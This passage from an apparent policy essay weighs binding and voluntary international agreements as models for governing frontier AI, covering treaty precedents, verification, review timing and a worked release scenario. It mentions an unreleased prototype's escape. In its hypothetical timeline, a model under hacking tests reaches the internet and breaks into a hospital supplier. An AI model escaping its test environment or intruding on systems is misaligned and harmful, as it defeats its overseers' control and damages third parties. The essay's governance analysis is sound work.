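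The same design makes the Paris Agreement easy to neglect. Fewer than 20 of its 195 parties submitted their new targets by the deadline of February 2025, although many did so later. The United States has left, rejoined and left again. In late 2025, the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3–2.5°C this century if countries met all their targets and by 2.8°C under current policies. The agreement's goal is well below 2°C. Both estimates are lower than projections from 2015, but cheaper solar power and batteries would have reduced emissions without any agreement, so no one can directly measure how much of the improvement the agreement caused.

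The Paris Agreement does not legally require countries to meet the emissions targets they set. An AI treaty modelled on it could be weaker than California's SB 53, a state law already in force that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write.

Pledges with no binding procedure have done worse. After a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut emissions by 20% by 2005, and Barrett reports that none of them did. The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad is also a voluntary standard for states. In *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, most informants in four rich countries said the code had led to no significant policy change, both 11 months and four years after its adoption. They were describing their own countries, so the study may have missed subtle effects, but they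 had little reason to understate what their governments had done.

### Inspection and the weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly built a very large weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. States later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger commercial and defence secrets.

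The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires states to declare their stocks and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons check them. By July 2023, the parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-parties, which gave American chemical companies a reason to support ratification.

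Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked much better for declared weapons than for hidden ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but international investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Any party can request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but none has ever done so. Governments may fear that a request would cause a diplomatic dispute or lead the other state to request an inspection of them in return.

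Differences other than inspection could also explain why the chemical and biological conventions had different results. States signed the chemical convention after the Cold War had ended, and Congress had already passed a law in 1985 ordering the destruction of most American chemical weapons. Biological weapons are also much harder to inspect, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample and the equipment has many peaceful uses.

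Training a frontier AI model takes a large data centre, which inspectors can find and count much as they can a chemical plant. But someone who steals a finished model can store it on a few disks, which are as easy to hide as a biological sample. Inspection therefore looks more promising for training and for tests at known sites than for tracing copies after a theft or an open release.

### Money laundering and bank capital

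Two financial bodies have changed countries' behavior without a treaty. Wheeler cited both in a Brookings commentary as models for AI standards. Their success depends on four steps that most voluntary AI commitments lack.

The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989, and it published 40 recommendations against money laundering the next year. Experts from other countries review each member's laws and practice, and the task force publishes graded results. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", and they agree to a plan for fixing those weaknesses. The worst cases go on a blacklist. National regulators expect banks to take the lists into account, so banks check transactions with listed countries more closely or stop doing business there. A listed country then has to reform to regain normal access to finance.

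In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. They tried to account for other problems that often worry investors in listed countries, but some of the decline may still have had other causes.

Countries responded to the Financial Action Task Force's peer reviews by changing their laws. The task force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. It also found that most were much less effective at using those laws to stop criminals. Peer review had improved the laws on paper more than it had reduced crime. An AI review that graded countries on whether they had a testing law could produce the same result.

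The Basel Committee, which central banks of rich countries set up in 1974, writes standards for bank capital, the shareholder money that absorbs losses. Its standards have no legal force until national regulators adopt them. More than 100 countries adopted its first accord, of 1988, and average capital at major banks in the leading economies rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets that year to 11.2% in 1996. A working group of the committee could not establish how much of that rise the accord had caused, because banks were also under market pressure to strengthen themselves. Banks also moved risks to where the formula did not count them, and the 2008 financial crisis showed how little protection the official ratios gave.

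Basel's peer reviews have had less influence on powerful members. In 2014, reviewers graded the EU "materially non-compliant" with parts of Basel III, the accord that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Lenders continued to fund European banks, and the EU kept most of the rules the reviewers had criticised.

Outsiders have long complained that both bodies impose rules they had no part in writing. In 2000, the task force published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of which was a member. Many were small islands that depended on access to foreign banks. The Basel Committee did not admit China, India or Brazil until 2009, although many developing countries had already adopted its standards. Both bodies have since given other countries more say. An AI standards body led by the United States, as the companies proposed at Évian, would probably face the same complaint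 from the start.

Financial blacklists work because member countries control something that outsiders need. Withholding advanced chips and frontier models could put similar pressure on most countries. It would put much less pressure on China, which is building its own, and none on the United States, which controls much of the supply.

### Negotiating time

Diplomacy is slow compared with AI development. The last column of the table shows how long each agreement took to come into effect, measured in four-month periods. Four months is roughly the time between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

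| Instrument | From start of talks to agreed text | From text to effect | Four-month periods before effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 9 months | 15 months | 4 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 2 years 8 months | 7 years 2 months | 21 |
| Paris Agreement | 4 years | 11 months | 3 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | About 3 years | 3 years | 9 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years | 4 years 3 months | 13 |
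| Task force recommendations | Under a year | No ratification needed | None |
| Basel III | About 15 months | 2 years, then phased in | 6 |

The nine-month figure for the Montreal Protocol somewhat understates how long the agreement took. States had already agreed in 1985 on the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that created a forum for ozone science, and the Protocol followed two and a half years later, according to WTO dates. States may have done some of the same groundwork for AI at the Bletchley, Seoul and Geneva meetings.

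Kyoto took seven years to take effect, partly because of its own conditions. Countries responsible for 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions had to ratify it first. After the United States refused, Russia had an effective veto, which it used to bargain. Supplementary agreements can also be slow. States adopted a protocol on the illegal tobacco trade in 2012, but it took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Some talks produce no agreement. Negotiations on a plastics treaty collapsed for a second time in August 2025, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

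Talks on autonomous weapons are the closest recent precedent for AI. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, states meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Experts have two years to write a text, and states have not decided whether it will be binding.

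Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported widespread support for a treaty halfway through the conference. But the parties decide by consensus, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding agreement. A two-thirds vote, which parties to the Montreal Protocol use to tighten limits, might have produced a stronger mandate, but the main military powers might have ignored it.

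Military secrecy makes autonomous weapons harder to negotiate over than civilian testing, so 13 years is not a forecast for frontier AI. A government may accept checks on a company's chatbot that it would refuse on its own drones. That distinction will be harder to keep if the same model is used for both.

### How much legal form explains

Sorting these agreements by legal form and result shows how little the form predicts.

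| | Clear change in conduct | Little change, or serious evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Montreal; Chemical Weapons Convention | Kyoto; Biological Weapons Convention |
| Not binding | Financial Action Task Force; first Basel accord | Toronto climate pledges; WHO recruitment code |

Paris does not fit either row, and someone could fairly move Basel to the right because of what happened in 2008. Eight well-known cases are also not a representative sample. Still, the agreements on the left, unlike those on the right, exposed those who broke the rules or stayed outside them to penalties such as lost trade or more expensive finance, and those who could impose the penalties had their own reasons to do so. Three of the four agreements on the left also had regular outside checks, although the pooled studies suggest that checks achieve little without consequences.

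Legal form still matters because some of these features are hard to create without it. Inspectors need legal authority to enter a private factory, and governments need laws to stop companies from trading with outsiders. Even the Basel standards became effective only when national regulators made them compulsory for banks. The IMF evidence also suggests that a formal promise can have a modest effect of its own.

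The greatest difficulty for AI is that the states with the most to regulate are the hardest to punish. The Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions and the lists of countries with weak money-laundering controls worked best on countries that depended on the members' markets. The United States and China would have to deter each other, as the United States and the European Union did over steel, and each would need a penalty it could impose without doing more damage to itself than to the other.

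## Choices in the design of an AI agreement

Governments that disagree about whether an AI agreement should be binding may still agree on many of its clauses. Several groups of researchers have drafted such clauses, and three of their designs are detailed enough to compare.

### Three published designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would qualify by passing laws that met agreed minimum standards and showing that it could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

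The idea comes largely from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls below the international standard, so governments have a strong reason to pass the audit.

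Trager and colleagues sketch demanding standards under which each country would license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed companies, so a developer that never applied would struggle to find anywhere to train. Certification would also work with lighter standards. A government that opposes licensing could still join an organisation that checked only whether countries require their developers to notify and publish.

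Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional treaty. Government safety institutes would set a threshold of computing power and test every model above it at intervals during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure that development paused. The proposal is unclear about what happens when tests are inconclusive, which would be common. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model's risk is acceptable, which suggests that doubt is enough to require a pause, but states have to impose one only once the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable.

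The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. California counts a model as frontier only above 10^26 operations, a hundred times the proposed limit, so the agreement would end frontier development. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it.

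| | Trager and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI | Civilian and military AI | All AI development |
| Trigger | Training above 10^24 operations, as an example | Training above a level that safety institutes set | Training above 10^22 operations |
| Who judges a model | The developer's home regulator | Safety institutes | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse |
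| Check on states | Audits of national regulators | Trade records, remote sensing, inspections | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence |
| Penalty for a state | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | Left open | Sanctions, and force as a last resort |

The leading companies have proposed something much lighter. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that the body was modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency supervises it. Without similar legal backing, an AI version could do little to a developer that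 refused to join or left.

Companies and governments already both support shared incident reporting. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident-reporting protocols, with the United States in the lead. Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, noted that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China. The national leaders who called for mandatory testing that week also wanted shared incident reporting, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), though they raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution to oversee the models. A common incident form is probably the easiest clause to negotiate, since it doesn't require anyone to delay a release.

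### Whom to bind

A treaty between states takes longer to put in place than a set of company promises, but it covers developers that would never volunteer. The two can work together, with company promises applying until national laws take effect.

The drafters also have to decide which developers to cover. Limiting the heaviest duties to companies with large revenues, as California does, would answer Kratsios's objection that safety rules protect established firms, but it would also exempt a well-funded start-up with no revenue, however dangerous its model.

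Published designs differ on whether an agreement should cover military AI. Trager and colleagues leave it out because they expect arms control to move slowly and think civilian rules could serve as a trial. Scholefield and colleagues want it included. Exempting military AI would make it much easier for the major powers to join, but a government could then avoid a review by moving a commercial project under its defence ministry. A narrower exemption would cover only models used exclusively by the armed forces and would end as soon as a company sold the same model to anyone else.

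### What sets off the duty

Most proposals use computing power as the trigger because developers plan it in advance and the chips are physical goods from a few suppliers. The proposed thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, would start at 10^21 operations. The campaign group PauseAI suggested 10^25, which is 10,000 times as high.

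Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. If a treaty's parties reviewed the threshold every three years, it would be too high for that capability by a factor of 27 by the next review. Annual meetings, which Miotti and Wasil proposed, would limit the error to a factor of three. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would limit it to about 20%.

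Measured capabilities are closer to what people fear than computing power is, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to use them as the trigger for rules. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a capability trigger comes too late for a rule about training, though it could still work for a rule about release. An agreement could use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide what they must do next. A large but harmless model would then need only a short examination, which partly answers the objection about over-regulation.

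Duties that start at a model's first internal use would cover models like the unreleased prototype in OpenAI's July escape, which duties that start at release would miss. An agreement could also stagger the duties, requiring a developer to secure its test environments from the start of training, report on internal use every quarter, and submit to an outside review only before release.

National laws give negotiators little common ground on what should trigger an agreement's requirements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union and South Korea used a numerical trigger. Of the 17 jurisdictions that defined general-purpose AI, 15 relied on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. The jurisdictions mostly regulated the same subjects in similar terms, but they would need to agree on a common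 list of covered models before recognizing each other's tests. Otherwise, a country might want to import a model that its partner had never tested.

### The duty and the cost of waiting

The lightest duties, publishing and notifying, take little time. A compulsory review takes longer, and how much it slows a developer depends on what the developer can do while it is under way.

Suppose a developer releases a model every 120 days, or 3.04 times a year. If it must stop for a 30-day review in each cycle, the cycle lasts 150 days and the rate falls to 2.43. If it can start on the next model during the review, each release comes 30 days later, but the rate need not fall. The table shows releases per year, with the loss in brackets.

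| Review | No work overlaps | Half the review overlaps with work | All of it overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.43 (20%) | 2.70 (11%) | 3.04 (none) |
| 90 days | 1.74 (43%) | 2.21 (27%) | 3.04 (none) |

Review of one model can realistically overlap fully with development of the next only if different people handle each, and if the company doesn't need customers' reactions or money from the first model before continuing. The developer must also be able to use the model internally during the review. Companies increasingly use their latest model to help build the next one, so delaying internal use would also slow the next model. That slowdown would appeal to governments worried about AI improving itself, and it is what opponents of binding rules have most reason to fear.

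The regulator also needs enough staff. Six developers on this schedule would submit about 18 models a year. At 30 days each, the reviews would take one team about 548 days. If the government funded only one team, that team would fall further behind every year, and developers would wait much longer than the promised 30 days. Two teams could keep up with 30-day reviews, but 90-day reviews would need five.

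The drafters must also say whether developers have to prove a model safe or officials have to prove it dangerous by the end of the review. Miotti and Wasil would put the burden on developers, as other high-risk industries do, though they concede that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti, another researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, assumes the burden will fall on officials. He suggests designing tests convincing enough to justify stopping a developer, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI system helps untrained people make a biological weapon. Such a trial could take longer than the review.

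One compromise is to allow deployment when the review period ends unless the regulator gives written reasons for a single extension of fixed length. Developers would know the longest they might have to wait, and a regulator with a specific concern would have time to investigate it. But a model could still be deployed even if the regulator had simply run out of time to finish its review.

### Legal force and mixed forms

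Drafters can give different clauses different legal force. Four mixed forms each answer part of the objection to a fully binding treaty.

**Binding procedures with voluntary limits.** The law requires developers to test, report and follow a safety framework, but lets them set the limits in that framework. California and the EU already do roughly this. This design answers the objection that a law would lock in limits based on today's guesses. But a developer that sets loose limits has to do little to meet them. A treaty could add a short list of minimum limits for the gravest dangers, such as a model giving substantial help with biological weapons, and leave the rest to companies.

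**A framework treaty with later protocols** lets states agree first on aims and institutions, then negotiate specific duties separately. The UN climate convention works this way, and the Manchester Compact could too. José Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who studied this option for AI, warn that a framework can be too broad. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the protocols in the original text with dates for negotiating them, and settling at the start how states will verify compliance. A government that is unsure about testing can join without accepting a testing protocol, but it may use the framework as an excuse never to negotiate one.

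**Pledges could become binding after a named event.** States could promise to require reviews once countries with most of the world's frontier computing power have passed the same law, which would address the fear of acting alone. The event could also be a model reaching a set capability, such as carrying out most AI research without help, or a disaster of a stated size. Under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, for example, the duty to pause takes effect only once the institutes report an unacceptable risk. Somebody has to declare that the event has happened, and the government whose company caused it will have a strong reason to disagree, so a panel that decides by majority would be safer than one that needs consensus.

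**A small group that others may join.** A few governments can agree faster than 190. Trager and colleagues suggest aiming to agree on the structure within six months after a summit and leaving the standards for later. A founding group of allies could share sensitive results more easily, but without China it would leave out a major developer state. Scher and colleagues would start with a council of the United States and China, which would cover most frontier development but have to function with very little trust. Both groups can coexist, with minimum standards for everyone and stricter ones among allies.

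### Verification

Limits on training are much harder to verify than a rule about release, because states have to be confident that no large group of chips is running in secret.

Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification method by feasibility. Customs and financial records, which show who bought chips, are the most feasible. Satellite images and power data, which can reveal data centres, come second, and inspections come third. Monitoring built into the chips is the least feasible for now. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could resist a capable state.

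Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with the power of 10,000. Below 100, detection may be quite difficult. Their draft nonetheless requires states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a number of chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025. They chose this threshold because 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts, but two years to reach 10^24, the level at which the ban starts. States would not need to search for clusters that small under an agreement limited to frontier models.

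Inspectors can check a sample of the chips at a declared site instead of every one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting with trial inspections, with inspectors checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitoring. If a state had tampered with one rack in a hundred, a random sample of 300 racks would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. Random checks would not reveal sites that a state has not declared, so inspectors would still need intelligence and informants. Scher and colleagues propose that states offer asylum to people who report secret projects.

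*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that some determined states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that verification methods have to make up for one another's weaknesses, and warns that combining them carelessly can create new ones. For example, sensors in a data centre might reassure a foreign government but give hackers another way in.

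These demands give opponents of a treaty a fair argument against strict limits on training, but a much weaker one against a review before release.

### Confidentiality

Tests and inspections can expose trade secrets, and governments may value those secrets as much as companies do. The Soviet Union's objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead.

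Trager and colleagues propose that home regulators inspect the companies and the international organisation inspect the regulators, which would keep foreigners out of the leading laboratories. They think an international body with access to frontier companies would probably leak valuable techniques, and note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to learn technological secrets. A state could propose a safety standard without revealing the technical reason for it, though other states would then be less likely to adopt it.

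Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach and would let inspectors see the training code and data on site. The inspectors would work under supervision, with a log of what they opened, and could not take storage devices away. Rivals would get much stronger assurance, but each government would have to let the other's experts study its best methods, and those experts could remember what they saw.

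For a rule about release, having each country inspect its own developers seems the better option, but its weakness is credibility. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared self-inspection to a sign in a lift saying that the building's owner had inspected the lift. An agreement could address this by letting other members watch some tests, or by giving every institute the same task and comparing their scores. Small countries without a testing institute could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, as Trager and colleagues propose.

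### Open models

An agreement could treat open and hosted models alike, exempt open models to help researchers and poorer countries, or set stricter conditions for open models because nobody can recall them after release.

A staged release would avoid some of this conflict. The developer would offer the model through its own servers for, say, 90 days and publish the weights only if nobody found a serious danger in that time. Researchers would get the weights later than they do now, but the developer could still withdraw the model during the period when attackers first try it. The case for a delay is weak when an equally capable model is already public, so the clause should not apply in that case.

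Existing models need a different rule. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models had already passed their limit of 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many of those had been published. Their proposal would let people keep using these models but ban training them further with more than 10^23 operations. This limit is meant to prevent large improvements and would do little to stop someone from removing a model's safeguards, which usually takes far less computing power.

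### Updating the rules

Lawyers can keep the duty to test in the treaty and put the tests and thresholds in an annex that is easier to change. Scher and colleagues go further by letting the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This time limit should make emergency changes less worrying to developers than permanent ones.

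Opponents of regulation also have reason to want a flexible annex. It should be as easy to loosen as to tighten, in case a test turns out to reject harmless models. A clause that ends the whole review requirement after five years unless the parties renew it would go further. Supporters would then have to produce evidence that the reviews had found something, but companies could also wait for the requirement to expire.

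### Penalties and withdrawal

National law can punish companies, preferably with fines tied to turnover. Punishing states is harder. Trager and colleagues address this with their most original clause, under which a country would keep its certificate only if it enforced the trade restrictions against uncertified countries.

Suppose Australia, Canada and Japan have certificates and a fourth country does not. If Japan keeps buying AI services from that country, it loses its certificate, and Australia and Canada must then restrict trade with Japan. These restrictions would apply unless governments organised to avoid them, whereas punishing a violator usually depends on governments finding the will to act.

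The same mechanism could make the agreement collapse. If the United States left, every other member would have to choose between keeping its certificate and keeping access to American AI. Most would probably choose American AI, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that one large market's departure could lead to a cascade of others. The clause therefore works best for keeping medium-sized countries in. A gradual penalty, such as higher fees or the loss of automatic recognition for test results, would be milder but easier to apply to a major power.

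Scher and colleagues' list of penalties begins with measures such as sanctions and visa bans and ends with sabotage or military strikes on data centres if a state is building superintelligence anyway. Parties would promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise. The threat might deter a small state, but against a large one it could cause a war over mistaken intelligence reports.

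Their withdrawal clause has a similar problem. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that has decided to race would be unlikely to give them up first. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. Finke's four months' notice is less demanding and more believable. For an agreement that covers only release, even a short notice period would be useful, because the remaining members could suspend their own duties before the departing state's companies gained much of a lead.

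### A release under one mixed agreement

Suppose the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea have signed an agreement that combines several of these clauses, and China has not. The agreement binds developers to a procedure but lets them set most of their own limits. It applies to a model once its training reaches 10^26 operations or a test shows a dangerous result. The institute in the developer's home country has 30 days to review the model, which can be extended once by another 30 days, and all members accept its findings. An American developer plans to release a new model on 1 September.

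1. **March.** The developer notifies the US authority that its training run will pass the threshold, and files its safety framework. It may not loosen its limits for this model afterwards.

A compute threshold can miss a capable model. Suppose a rival in Japan finds a more efficient method and reaches the same capability with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. It would have no duty to notify anyone. The capability trigger would catch its model only if the company ran the right tests and reported the results honestly. Institutes could buy access to models below the threshold and test a few at random, but only after release.

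2. **June.** Training ends, and the developer's staff start using the model. The agreement requires secure test environments and a report of any serious incident within five days.

*Harm before release.* During a test of its hacking ability, the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a hospital supplier. The review has not begun, so it could not have helped. The authority can order the developer to stop the tests, and other laboratories can learn of the fault from the report. Only an earlier inspection of the test environment might have prevented the attack.

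3. **2 August.** The 30-day review begins. The developer gives the US institute the version it intends to sell and another with the safeguards off. The institute finds that the model has crossed the developer's own limit for hacking.

A national testing institute could be captured by the company it evaluates or by its own government. For example, the US institute might depend on the company's engineers to run the tests, while the White House wants an American model on the market first. If the institute's managers describe the result as borderline and approve the release, every other member of the agreement must accept that decision. The agreement could guard against this by letting any two members demand a second test by another institute. But the US government would then have to show a foreign institute a model it regards as a national asset, and it might refuse.

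4. **31 August.** In this case the institute reports the result honestly and extends the review to 1 October, so that the developer can add safeguards and have them tested.

On 10 September a company in China, which is outside the agreement, publishes the weights of a model with hacking ability similar to the American model's. Members can keep the company's services out of their markets, but they cannot stop people from downloading the model. Holding back the American model now protects very few people. The agreement could let a review end early once an institute's tests confirm that an equally dangerous model is public. That would answer the complaint that rules let outsiders take the lead, but it would also let any outsider shorten members' reviews by publishing a comparable model first.

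5. **1 October.** The safeguards pass, and the developer releases the model in every member state. It must go on reporting incidents, and the institute tests the model again after each major update.

6. **November.** A researcher finds a way around the safeguards, as happened with Fable 5. Under the agreement, the institute scores how much the weakness adds to what attackers can already do and gives the developer ten days to repair it. It can suspend the model at once only if the score is above a published level. Any suspension must apply on the same terms in every member state, so a hospital in Seoul would get the model back on the same day as one in Chicago.
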